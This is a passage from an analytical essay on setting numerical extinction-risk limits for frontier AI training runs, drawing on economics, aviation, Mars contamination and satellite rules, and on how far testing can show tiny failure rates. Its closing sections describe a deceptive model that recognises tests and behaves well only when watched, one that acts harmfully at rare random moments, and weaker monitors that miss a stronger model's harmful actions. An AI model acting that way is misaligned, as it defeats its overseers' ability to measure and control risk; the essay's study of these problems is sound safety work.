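An experiment that was expected to kill 120 bystanders would never get permission. The most conservative bound from another group, Busza and colleagues, allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. Kent then asked what limit would be consistent with radiation protection rules. Even with no weight on future generations and no special aversion to disaster, the answer was about 1 in 10 billion per year, which is 0.6 expected deaths per year with the population of the time, or 0.8 with today's. Kent thought there was a respectable case for a limit many orders of magnitude smaller if future lives count.

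These bounds were upper limits on the risk, based on cosmic-ray evidence, and the actual risk may have been zero. Busza and colleagues also had theoretical reasons to rule out the disaster. But Kent was right to object to the claim that the bounds were reassuring by themselves. A regulator that cannot show that a risk to everyone is below 1 in 50 million should not describe it as negligible.

The same method gives a much looser limit for an activity that saves lives, as AI might by speeding up medicine, than for a collider, which produces knowledge. Suppose that frontier AI prevents 100,000 deaths per year. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the break-even extinction risk, at which expected deaths equal deaths prevented, is 1 in 80,000 per year. If extinction would also prevent a thousand future lives for each present one, the break-even risk falls to about 1 in 80 million per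 year. Russell's limit is close to this figure and implies 80 expected deaths per year among people now alive.

### Weighing extinction against growth

The economist Charles Jones, at Stanford, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for getting richer. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), a society uses AI for *T* years and then stops. While it uses AI, consumption grows at a rate *g* per year, and there is a constant chance *δ* per year that AI kills everyone. Society chooses *T* to maximise

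expected utility = e<sup>−δT</sup> × u(c<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gT</sup>)

The first factor is the chance of surviving. The second is the utility *u*, or wellbeing, that people get from their final level of consumption, which starts at c<sub>0</sub>. The best moment to stop is when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, because they value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. It rises as people get richer, because another car or holiday adds less while life remains just as valuable. If AI raises growth to 10% per year and carries a 1% yearly risk, the right side is 10, so people should continue until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

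The time this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to people. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of life then takes 40 years to reach 10, when people consume 55 times as much as they do now. By then, the chance that AI has killed everyone is 1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or 33%. Economists measure the curvature of utility with a number, γ, which is 1 for log utility and higher when extra consumption loses value faster.

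| Curvature of utility | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Extinction risk taken | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 61% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% | 9.5% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% | 5.2% |

The last column follows from the same equation and is closer to a limit. It gives the risk at which people would be no better off than if they had never used AI. With log utility, they would rather use AI with a 60% chance of extinction than keep today's standard of living forever, which many readers will take as a reason to reject log utility.

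The results are also very sensitive to the yearly risk, which is uncertain. Doubling it from 1% to 2% lowers the right side of the equation to 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so people should not use AI at all, whatever the curvature. Under log utility, the best policy therefore changes from accepting a one in three chance of extinction to accepting none.

When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a maximum that no amount of consumption can exceed, so even infinite consumption would justify only a limited risk of extinction. With Jones's starting values, the limit on a one-off risk is 14% when γ is 2 and about 8% when it is 3. With log utility, wellbeing has no maximum, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

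Jones's model is most useful for making these assumptions explicit. It is a poor basis for a permit because it assumes everyone shares equally in the growth. Someone whose income would not rise should accept no risk for the sake of growth. The simple model also compares AI now with no AI ever, although a society might be able to get most of the growth later at lower risk.

### Weighing extinction against longer lives

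In a fuller version of the model, Jones lets AI improve medicine as well as raise incomes. People with sharply curved utility then accept much larger risks, because they are trading one risk of death against another rather than against extra income.

Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will die of something. Suppose the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, and people kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they might live about 1,400 years. It would then increase life expectancy as long as

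(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

where *p* is the chance that it kills everyone. The break-even value of *p* is about 97%.

That number depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If AI added ten years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 20%. It would be 2.4% for one added year and 0.2% for one added month. The interests of old and young people also conflict, which the averages don't show. If AI added 20 years to every life, someone with 8 years left would gain from any gamble with less than a 71% chance of death, while a child with 70 years left should refuse anything above 22%.

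Bostrom's practical advice changes when he also considers delay. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the population. If launching superintelligence today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, then each year of waiting means that 0.75% of people die who would have had an 80% chance of a very long life. Waiting is therefore worthwhile roughly as long as safety research reduces the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points per year. A society that could cut the risk from 20% to 10% in five years should wait, even though 20% is far below the break-even figure. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

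Even on Bostrom's premises, a regulator could not sensibly adopt a break-even risk of 97% as a limit, because that figure applies only if the choice is between taking the gamble now and never taking it. A regulator reviewing one run can usually ask the company to come back in a year with better safeguards.

The paper deliberately counts only people who already exist. Bostrom's earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), counted the vast number of people who might live if humanity spreads through space. On that view, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers start from different moral assumptions, so they don't contradict each other, but a regulator would have to choose between those assumptions before using either result.

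### Asking the people at risk

The strongest objection to all these calculations is that they let an economist or a company decide what eight billion other people should risk, when none of those people can opt out of an extinction. In ordinary medicine, a surgeon may recommend an operation with a 5% death rate but may not perform it on a patient who has refused, even if the patient would probably be better off.

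The unequal distribution of gains strengthens the objection. A successful run may make its developer's owners and staff extremely rich and will bring some benefit to everyone else, but if a run ends in extinction, everyone dies. Saunders argues that people with a lot of money or power at stake should never make such decisions alone. Saunders also distrusts those who have spent years trying to make a system safe, because they find it hard to think critically about its dangers. The principles call for the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow, including the public and people outside the United States if possible. They also require the benefits to exceed the risks by a wide margin, perhaps tenfold, in case the calculations are wrong.

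Unanimous consent is impossible, and giving every person a veto would also block vaccines and dams. Refusing to build AI imposes a burden on people too, particularly those dying of a disease it might help cure. Governments normally decide on everyone's behalf after some public debate, but one country's government would still be accepting a risk for the rest of the world.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. They were more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another September poll, in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.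 But in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

These answers measure concern and support for policies, so they can't be turned into a tolerable probability. Someone who is "concerned" might accept a 1 in 1,000 risk or refuse a 1 in a billion one. A useful survey would have to state the harm, the period and the benefits, and offer delay as an alternative. It might ask whether people would accept a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction over ten years in return for a cure for most cancers, and whether their answer would change if they could have the cure five years later at a tenth of the risk. Even then, few people intuitively grasp the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million, and their answers would probably depend heavily on the wording.

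For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society in the autumn of 2024. The specialists generally agreed that risk thresholds need a justification, but not on what it should be. The options included limits from other industries, cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion and people's preferences. They agreed more readily that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Setting them jointly may be the most practical form of consent available, since a panel with several kinds of members can at least ensure that the people with the most to gain do not choose the number.

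### Declining to name a number

Some people think choosing a number is a mistake. One alternative is a red line, which Schuett and colleagues define as a model capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards accompany it. For example, a government might forbid systems that can copy themselves onto other computers without permission, without estimating how likely they are to cause a disaster. This avoids false precision and leaves companies no risk estimate to skew in their own favour. But the government still has to judge which capabilities are dangerous enough to forbid, and a red line gives no guidance on models just below it.

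Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, favour a halt. They consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and wholly inconsistent with how governments treat other dangers, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against events that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

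One proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>, until developers can build superintelligence without catastrophic risk. That might take decades. Companies would not have to estimate the risk of a run, and inspectors would only have to measure computation instead of judging those estimates. If risk estimates are as poor as most experts believe, this is a serious advantage over any numerical limit on risk.

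Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would give up benefits from more capable AI, hurt the industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think it would also need almost every country to take part, because a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Another drawback, in Bostrom's argument, is that people would die during the halt whom a safe superintelligence might have saved.

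A halt also postpones the choice of a number, because someone eventually has to decide that superintelligence has become safe enough. Scher and colleagues cite a public statement that proposes a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. No scientist could honestly promise zero risk, so even if scientists agreed that the remaining risk was 1 in 10,000, they would still have to decide whether that counted as safe.

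A regulator setting a total for extinction risk could reasonably start with Russell's 1 in 100 million per year, or about 1 in 10 million over ten years. This number is strict enough to respect the people who would bear the risk without sharing much of the gain, and it doesn't rely on a forecast of miracle cures, though the comparison with reactors doesn't prove that it is right. The total can be looser for disasters that most people would survive. The budget in the opening example, a 1 in 10,000 chance over ten years of an accident that kills a million people or more, would allow about 10 expected deaths per year if each accident killed a million.

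## Dividing a total risk among many runs

Once a regulator has chosen a total risk, it has to divide that total into limits for each run. The opening example divided 1 in 10,000 equally among a hundred runs. Aviation regulators and the scientists who protect Mars from Earth's microbes have divided a total risk in a similar way. American rules for falling satellites limit the risk from each object but not the sum. Risk is harder to divide among training runs than in any of these cases, because many runs could fail for the same reason.

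### Adding up small risks

Suppose developers start twenty frontier runs a year for ten years, and each run has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people or more. If *p* is the risk of one run and *n* is the number of runs, the chance of at least one such accident is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup> ≈ 18%

To hold the ten-year total to 1 in 1,000, the regulator could allow each run a risk of only about 5 in a million. When the total is this small, the formula gives almost the same answer as multiplying *p* by *n*, so the regulator can divide the total by *n* to get the limit for each run. The stricter total suggested for extinction, 1 in 10 million over ten years, would limit each of the 200 runs to 1 in 2 billion.

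The regulator has to forecast the number of runs before it can divide the total risk among them. If it plans for 200 runs and developers start 600, the total risk triples even though every run meets its limit. The regulator can reduce the shares of later runs when it notices, but it can't undo the risk that earlier runs have already created.

The limit for a run also has to cover all its dangers together. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers tend to judge each type of risk separately in their safety frameworks, which often have no criteria for overall risk. If a regulator applied a limit of 5 in a million separately to cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, a run could pass with a risk of 4 in a million from each, or 12 in a million altogether.

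### How aviation reached one in a billion

Aviation's limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour came from dividing an accident rate. In the 1960s, British regulators certifying Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours. They attributed roughly 10% of these to faults in the aircraft's systems, so they wanted such faults to cause fewer than one accident per 10 million hours in the new design.

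To check this target directly, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results. The regulators found this impractical, as the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) recounts in guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than a hundred "failure conditions" that could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

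1/1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight-hour

*System Design and Analysis*, the European version from the former Joint Aviation Authorities, says that the regulators chose the figure of a hundred "arbitrarily". An aircraft with a thousand such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a total risk ten times the target. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed with it have proved acceptably safe in service, but it doesn't treat the number as a goal for the accident rate.

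The regulators also never relied on the number alone. Under their rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely, and engineers must check whether failures that look independent could have a common cause, such as a fire, a burst tyre or a maintenance error. The JAA did not apply the probability method directly to software, because nobody could tell how many errors remained after testing. A company that applied the billion-to-one limit to an AI model would therefore be using it for something much like the software that the JAA excluded.

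Britain's Military Aviation Authority instead limits the total risk. Its *RA 1230* caps the combined chance of losing a military aircraft to any technical fault at 1 in a million per flying hour. This removes the need to guess how many failure conditions there are, but someone has to add up the risks from all of them, which Concorde's regulators wanted to avoid.

### A shared allowance for contaminating Mars

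Microbes carried on a spacecraft might grow on Mars and ruin the search for native life. In 1969, the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, capped the total chance of this across all missions at 1 in 1,000, according to the National Academies' *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006). Each spacefaring nation received a share of this total and divided it among its own missions. *When Biospheres Collide* (2015), an official NASA history, lists each nation's share.

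The limits on contaminating Mars are the closest precedent for a per-run limit on AI, since they included a total risk for the whole world, a share for each country and an estimate for each mission. They were also meant to be temporary. The National Academies quote advice from 1959 that Mars needed protection only until astronauts could study it. Nobody has proposed a similar end date for limits on the risks of AI training.

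To estimate a mission's risk, scientists combined the chances that microbes would survive the journey, come loose on the surface and grow there. Suppose a lander carries 10,000 microbes, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the surface alive and then a 1 in 100,000 chance of growing there. The mission's estimated risk is about 1 in 10,000. If scientists revise the chance of growth to 1 in 10 million, the estimate falls to 1 in a million, even though the lander still carries 10,000 microbes.

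As scientists learned more about Mars, they steadily lowered their estimates of the chance that microbes from Earth would grow there. In 1978, an American scientific board set new values of this probability for several planets, and spacecraft to Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune could then meet their contamination limits without any decontamination. The lower estimates may well have been right, but the precautions depended on a probability that nobody could measure.

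The National Academies describe the chance of contaminating Mars as "difficult if not impossible" to estimate. After 1978, NASA looked for simpler procedures with less mathematical modelling, and a report to COSPAR in 1984 gave the calculation a much smaller role. Planners now categorize missions by destination and type, and each category has its own precautions. AI companies' capability thresholds resemble these categories, so AI policy began with roughly the kind of rule that planetary protection adopted after trying to divide a total probability among missions.

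### A limit for each satellite but not for the sum

Under US government guidelines dating from 2001, a spacecraft falling back to Earth should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone. The Federal Communications Commission applies this limit to each commercial satellite, and the Federal Aviation Administration licenses rockets one launch at a time. Neither agency caps the total risk, although newer guidelines advise operators of large satellite networks to limit their cumulative risk.

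The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), written at Congress's request, puts the expected number of people hurt or killed on the ground at 0.07 for 2021 and about 0.6 for 2035, the latter being roughly one person every two years. Six thousand objects that each just met the per-object limit would produce the same 0.6. Spread over eight billion people, that is an average risk of only about 1 in 13 billion per year, so the increase wouldn't exceed a limit on individual risk either.

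The forecast assumed that debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites would reach the ground. SpaceX objected that its satellites burn up completely and that the analysis relied on a 23-year-old NASA study, according to AVweb's *SpaceX Denies Public at Risk From Starlink Debris*. By then, 358 Starlink satellites had come down with no reports of debris on the ground. Debris would usually fall in the sea, so the lack of reports is limited evidence that the satellites burn up completely. The Aerospace Corporation, which had done the analysis for the FAA, replied that it was reviewing the data with SpaceX and others, KEYT reported.

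The FAA had already acknowledged that the risk would hardly rise if SpaceX was right. Starlink accounted for more than 85% of the predicted total, so the forecast depended mostly on whether one design burns up. Even many separate assessments would not help if they all made the same mistake about that design.

The FCC also asked whether it should regulate cumulative risk. Operators of large networks generally preferred a limit for each satellite, while other commenters wanted a limit on the total. The AI companies with the most runs would have the same reason to support limiting the risk of each run without adding up the total.

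### When runs share a flaw

The formula for adding risks assumes that runs fail independently, but AI runs probably don't. Developers use similar methods and data, and they train new models on the outputs of older ones. Amodei's account of similar incidents at several companies in 2026 suggests that some faults are shared across the industry.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that current training methods have a hidden flaw. If the flaw exists, each run has an even chance of causing an accident that kills a million people or more. If it doesn't exist, every run is safe. An assessor who looks at one run will correctly estimate its risk as 0.5%. Ten independent runs with that risk would have a 4.9% chance of at least one accident, but the true chance here is

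1% × (1 − 0.5<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 1%

since there is a 99% chance that no flaw exists and all ten runs are safe. The difference grows with more runs:

| Source of the risk, with 0.5% per run | Chance of at least one accident in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| One possible flaw, shared by all the runs | 1% |
| A new possible flaw every ten runs | 9.6% |
| Independent risks | 39% |

The assessor would report 0.5% for every run in all three cases. The regulator therefore also has to know what the runs have in common to calculate the total risk, even if the estimate for each run is perfect.

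If the individual estimates are right, adding them can exaggerate the chance of an accident but can't understate it. A cautious regulator might accept that, but adding the estimates would block some runs that add very little risk. In the ten-run example, the tenth run adds only about 1 in 100,000 to the chance of an accident, because if the flaw existed, one of the first nine runs would almost certainly have caused an accident already.

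The danger is greater when the estimates share a mistake. Suppose 200 runs each appear to carry a risk of 5 in a million, but every estimate assumes that a certain monitoring method works. If there is a 1% chance that the method fails, which would raise each run's risk to 1 in 1,000, the ten-year total is about 2.8 in 1,000, nearly three times the budget of 1 in 1,000. Accounting for that chance would have raised the estimate for each run to about 15 in a million. Adding up the risks of individual runs can also miss harm that requires two models working together, if assessors study each model alone.

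Aviation's search for common causes of failure would be worth copying. A company could list the data, methods, parent models and safeguards that a new run shares with earlier ones, and estimate what would happen if each failed everywhere at once.

Safe runs should lower the estimate. After one run without an accident, the chance that the flaw exists falls from 1% to about 0.5%. After ten, it is about 1 in 100,000, and the risk of the next run is about 1 in 200,000. But these figures hold only if a flaw would show up quickly, and criminals may take years to find the most harmful use of a model.

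More capable models may also bring new flaws. A model that can't recognise when it is being tested can't behave well only during tests, so its safe record is poor evidence about a successor that can recognise them. To address this, a regulator could give each generation of similar models one share of the risk budget. It would then have to decide when a new generation begins, possibly before anyone has trained the first model in it.

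### Ways to allot the shares

When the FAA considered an annual limit on risk from falling satellites, it was unsure how to divide that limit among applicants. The options included first come, first served, equal shares, and a rolling average. It was also unclear whether a satellite should count toward the year it launches or the year it falls, which can be hard to predict. A regulator of training runs would face the same choices and could consider others.

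Giving every run an equal share of the total risk is simplest, but a minor update then gets the same allowance as the largest run in history. Companies could also get a larger allowance by splitting one run into several. Giving each developer an equal share would remove that incentive, although the regulator would have to reserve some of the budget for new companies.

A regulator could instead allot risk in proportion to the computation each run uses. If the total were 1 in 1,000, a run that used 2% of the computation forecast for the decade would receive 20 in a million. A company would gain nothing by splitting a run, and inspectors could check the amount of computation in advance. But this method gives the largest allowance to the runs most likely to be dangerous, and a company could obtain a looser limit by making its run bigger.

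Allotting risk according to expected benefit makes more sense in principle. A model designed to find new antibiotics might justify a larger share than one designed to write advertisements. But frontier models are general-purpose, so the same model may do both, and every applicant can claim that its model will help find cures.

An auction would make companies back their claims with money. It could also reward safety if companies could trade their shares of the total risk. Suppose two developers each hold a share of 5 in a million. One can train its model at a risk of 2 in a million, while the other needs 8 in a million. The safer developer sells its spare 3 in a million to the other, both runs go ahead, and the total risk stays at 10 in a million. Governments use similar markets to limit pollution at a lower cost.

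Pollution markets depend on measuring emissions, but nobody can directly measure the risk of a training run. Pricing that risk would also give companies a stronger reason to underestimate it. If risk allowances were auctioned, the highest bidder would be the company that expected the most profit, and that profit may have little to do with the public benefit.

Correlation creates another problem for trading, because two runs with the same individual risk can add different amounts to the total. In the ten-run example, a tenth run with the shared flaw adds about 0.001 percentage points, whereas one with an unrelated flaw might add 0.5. The market would list both as a risk of 0.5%. Replacing the first with the second could therefore multiply the added risk by about 500 without changing the recorded total.

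First come, first served is probably the worst of the methods for AI. It is easy to administer and fits the way risks accumulate, but it encourages companies to train as early as possible, before a rival uses up the budget, even if they have not had time to improve their safeguards.

The least bad starting point seems to be for the regulator to give each developer an equal, untradeable share of the total risk and hold some in reserve. The regulator could allocate the reserve on fixed dates and compare all applications together, so that companies would gain nothing by applying first. It could favor runs with better evidence of safety or a clear public benefit. It could allow trading later if risk estimates became reliable enough to support a market.

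### Who would hold the total

Extinction would affect every country, so national risk budgets for it add up. If the United States and China each allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction over a decade, everyone in both countries would face about 2 in 1,000. Ten countries with the same budget would bring the total to about 1%.

COSPAR's arrangement for Mars shows that an international body can hold one total risk budget and let each government divide its own share. As in early space exploration, only a few countries matter in frontier AI. But a government that gave up part of its Mars allowance lost some scientific missions, whereas one that gave up part of an AI allowance might expect to lose money and military power. Governments would also argue over whether to divide the budget equally, by population, which would favour India, or by existing computation, which would favour the United States.

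Companies could also move their work abroad. The FAA warns that even new rules on cumulative risk would not cover satellites that foreign companies launch from outside the United States, and that an operator could launch part of its network outside the agency's jurisdiction. A developer with data centres in several countries could do the same with training runs unless those countries agreed to count each run's risk against either the developer's home country or the country where the run takes place.

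A single country outside the arrangement could exceed the whole world's risk budget. If one of its runs carried a 1 in 100 risk of extinction, that run alone would carry ten times the risk allowed by a world budget of 1 in 1,000. Even if the members forbade all their own runs, the outsider's risk would remain. The members would probably do better to set a separate budget for the runs they control, after allowing for the risk from outsiders, and to publish it alongside the world total so that readers don't confuse the two.

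### One-off risk, continuing risk and waiting

The risk that a model escapes during testing ends when the test does, so a single number for each run works well as a limit. Published or stolen weights create a risk that continues for as long as people can use the model, so a limit on that risk also needs to state the period it covers.

Suppose developers release twenty models a year, and each stays in use for five years with a risk of 1 in a million per year. About a hundred models will then be in use at any time, with a combined risk of 1 in 10,000 per year. Over ten years, this would use up a total budget of 1 in 1,000 and leave nothing for risks during training.

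*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) examines how the speed of progress affects total risk. It distinguishes state risk, which comes from having a dangerous technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing a new one. In its model, the chance of survival is e<sup>−X</sup>, where *X* is the risk at each moment, summed over time.

With state risk alone, faster progress lowers total risk if there are safer technologies ahead, because society spends less time at the dangerous stage. If progress stops at a stage with constant risk, catastrophe eventually becomes certain. The same is true of any fixed risk budget that a regulator renews forever, although at 1 in 100 million per year, the chance of extinction would take about 69 million years to reach 50%.

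In the model, the yearly transition risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk doesn't change. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk and therefore doubles the total. If ζ is above 1, simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than the same experiments run one after another.

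The shared flaw is a reason to expect this for accidents that most people survive. Ten simultaneous runs would cause an average of 0.05 accidents, because in the 1% of cases where the flaw exists, about five runs would fail. If developers did one run at a time and stopped after the first accident, the average would fall to 0.01. Doing one run at a time can't help in this way with extinction, because nobody would survive to stop the next run.

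Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster progress would probably lower the total risk or leave it unchanged if society regulates it optimally. Richer societies would spend more on survival and would have more reason to protect a future they expect to be better. But faster progress can raise the total risk if safety policy does not respond to it. AI regulation is hardly optimal at present, and the paper's examples of transition risk include an AI system with an unknown but immediate impact. The general case for faster progress is therefore weak when the training run itself creates the danger.

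Whether waiting uses less of the budget depends on what would change in the meantime. Suppose existing AI systems carry a risk of 20 in a million per year, and a new model would halve it by strengthening defences, but training the model has a one-off risk of 5 in a million. Over ten years, the totals are:

- train now: 5 + (10 × 10) = 105 in a million
- wait a year: 20 + 5 + (9 × 10) = 115 in a million.

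Waiting would be worse even if a year of safety research removed all the training risk and brought the second total down to 110. If the model did not improve defences, the existing systems would contribute a risk of 200 in a million whenever the company trained it. A year's delay that cut the training risk from 5 to 2 would then reduce the total from 205 to 202.

Most companies would say that their model would strengthen defences, as in the first example, so a regulator should ask for evidence. It should also avoid a risk budget that resets every January, because a company could then delay a run from December to January and receive a new allowance for the same risk. A rolling total over several years would remove most of that advantage.

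## What testing can show about very small probabilities

The most direct evidence that a run meets a limit such as 5 in a million would come from testing a model many times and counting its failures. Before the run starts, a company can test only earlier models or checkpoints. Even with a finished model, showing that a probability is very small takes an enormous number of tests.

### The rule of three

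Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. After a clean record of *n* trials, testers can ask how large *p* could be before such a record would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the largest plausible *p* satisfies

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

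p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the limit is 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean trials, or 4.6 million for 99% confidence. If one trial fails, 95% confidence takes about 4.7 million trials in total. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in a million or worse would pass all 3 million trials at most 5% of the time, not that the tested system has a 95% chance of being safe.

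Nobody can repeat a training run 3 million times, so a trial has to be something smaller, such as one task. But the limit covers everything the model does, so the risk per task has to be far below the limit. If a model will carry out a billion tasks, and the total chance of catastrophe must stay below 5 in a million, the chance per task must stay below 5 in 10<sup>15</sup>. Showing this would take 600 trillion clean tests. With 10,000 copies of the model each completing one test per second, this would take about 1,900 years.

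### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Aviation engineers met this problem when computers began to control aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

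Testers might save time by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

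There is an exception for systems that act rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to find a failure depends on how often the system acts in service:

| How often the system acts | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
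| Once a month | 16 days |

An AI model that made one important decision a month might be testable in this way. But someone has to check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it, and the most widely used models handle billions of requests a day.

Butler and Finelli also rejected having separate teams write several versions of a program so that one version could work when another failed. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 uses would fail together once in 10 billion uses only if their failures are independent. Nobody could confirm independence by experiment at such low rates. A company would face the same difficulty if it multiplied the failure rate of an AI model by the failure rate of the system that monitors it.

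Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion partly from a record of real failures. To reach an average of 289 units of time between failures, programmers debugging a military-style command and control system had to test it for 22 times that long. Reaching an average of 1,054 units took 70 times that average in testing. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

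A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long record without failures after each change. This would be a serious burden for AI companies, which update their models often.

A strict reliability requirement can be reasonable even when nobody can show that a system meets it, and Littlewood and Strigini did not dismiss such requirements as pointless. Even at 1 failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, but says that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, adds that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one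 meaningful case, and may miss chances to reduce risk if they never try.

### What prior belief can add

Engineers usually have reasons besides testing to trust a system, such as a simple design or a good record with similar systems. Bayesian methods express this trust as a prior belief and combine it with the test results. But the resulting estimate then depends on the prior belief, and at very low failure rates there are too few tests to correct a bad one.

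Software reliability researchers have since developed conservative Bayesian methods to reduce this dependence. The assessor states only one modest belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million", and then assumes the worst about everything else.

Suppose this assessor wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. The rule of three would require 300,000 clean tests. The worst case consistent with the assessor's statement is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in a million and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 100,000. The odds in favour of the lower rate start at 9 to 1. Each clean test raises them slightly, because a system with the higher rate is more likely to fail a test. They reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 83,000 clean tests, so the prior belief saves almost three-quarters of the testing.

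But no number of clean tests can raise this assessor's confidence in 1 in a million above 90%. In the worst case, there is a 10% chance that the rate is only slightly higher, and tests can't distinguish two rates that are almost the same. Conservative methods therefore use evidence well, but they don't create confidence in a stricter limit than the prior belief supports.

Some versions start from the probability that a program has no dangerous faults at all. An engineer might use a mathematical proof of correctness to defend a high probability for a small program. A high probability would be much harder to defend for a frontier model, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from code that someone wrote and can read.

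### Why AI tests show even less

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Even rewording a question can change how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a separate model to reword each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways that were not meant to trick the model under test. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They put the chance at 28% for the worst rewording, which asked for the "leading method" to encourage xenophobic "stances".

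A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a model that pretends to be harmless during training so that it can cause harm later. Suppose such a model recognises 99.9% of tests. If it passed 3 million tests, only about 3,000 of them would show what it does when it believes the situation is real. By the rule of three, those 3,000 would rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, not one above 1 in a million. The testers would not know this, because they couldn't tell which tests had fooled the model.

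A dangerous model could escape detection without recognising tests. It could act harmfully at random, rarely enough to get through training but often enough that it would eventually do harm in use, because a model usually spends far more time in use than in training.

Testers also can't stage a catastrophe. They can check whether a model gives correct instructions for making a pathogen, but they can't release the pathogen to measure the harm. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, has proposed using a "catastrophe detector" instead, a program that examines a proposed action and flags large-scale harm. It does not yet know how to build one. Its default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system, with extra time and the chance to question the model being tested. But if the stronger model can find harmful actions that the weaker one cannot recognise, the measured failure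 rate could be zero however dangerous the stronger model is.

### Making rare outputs common

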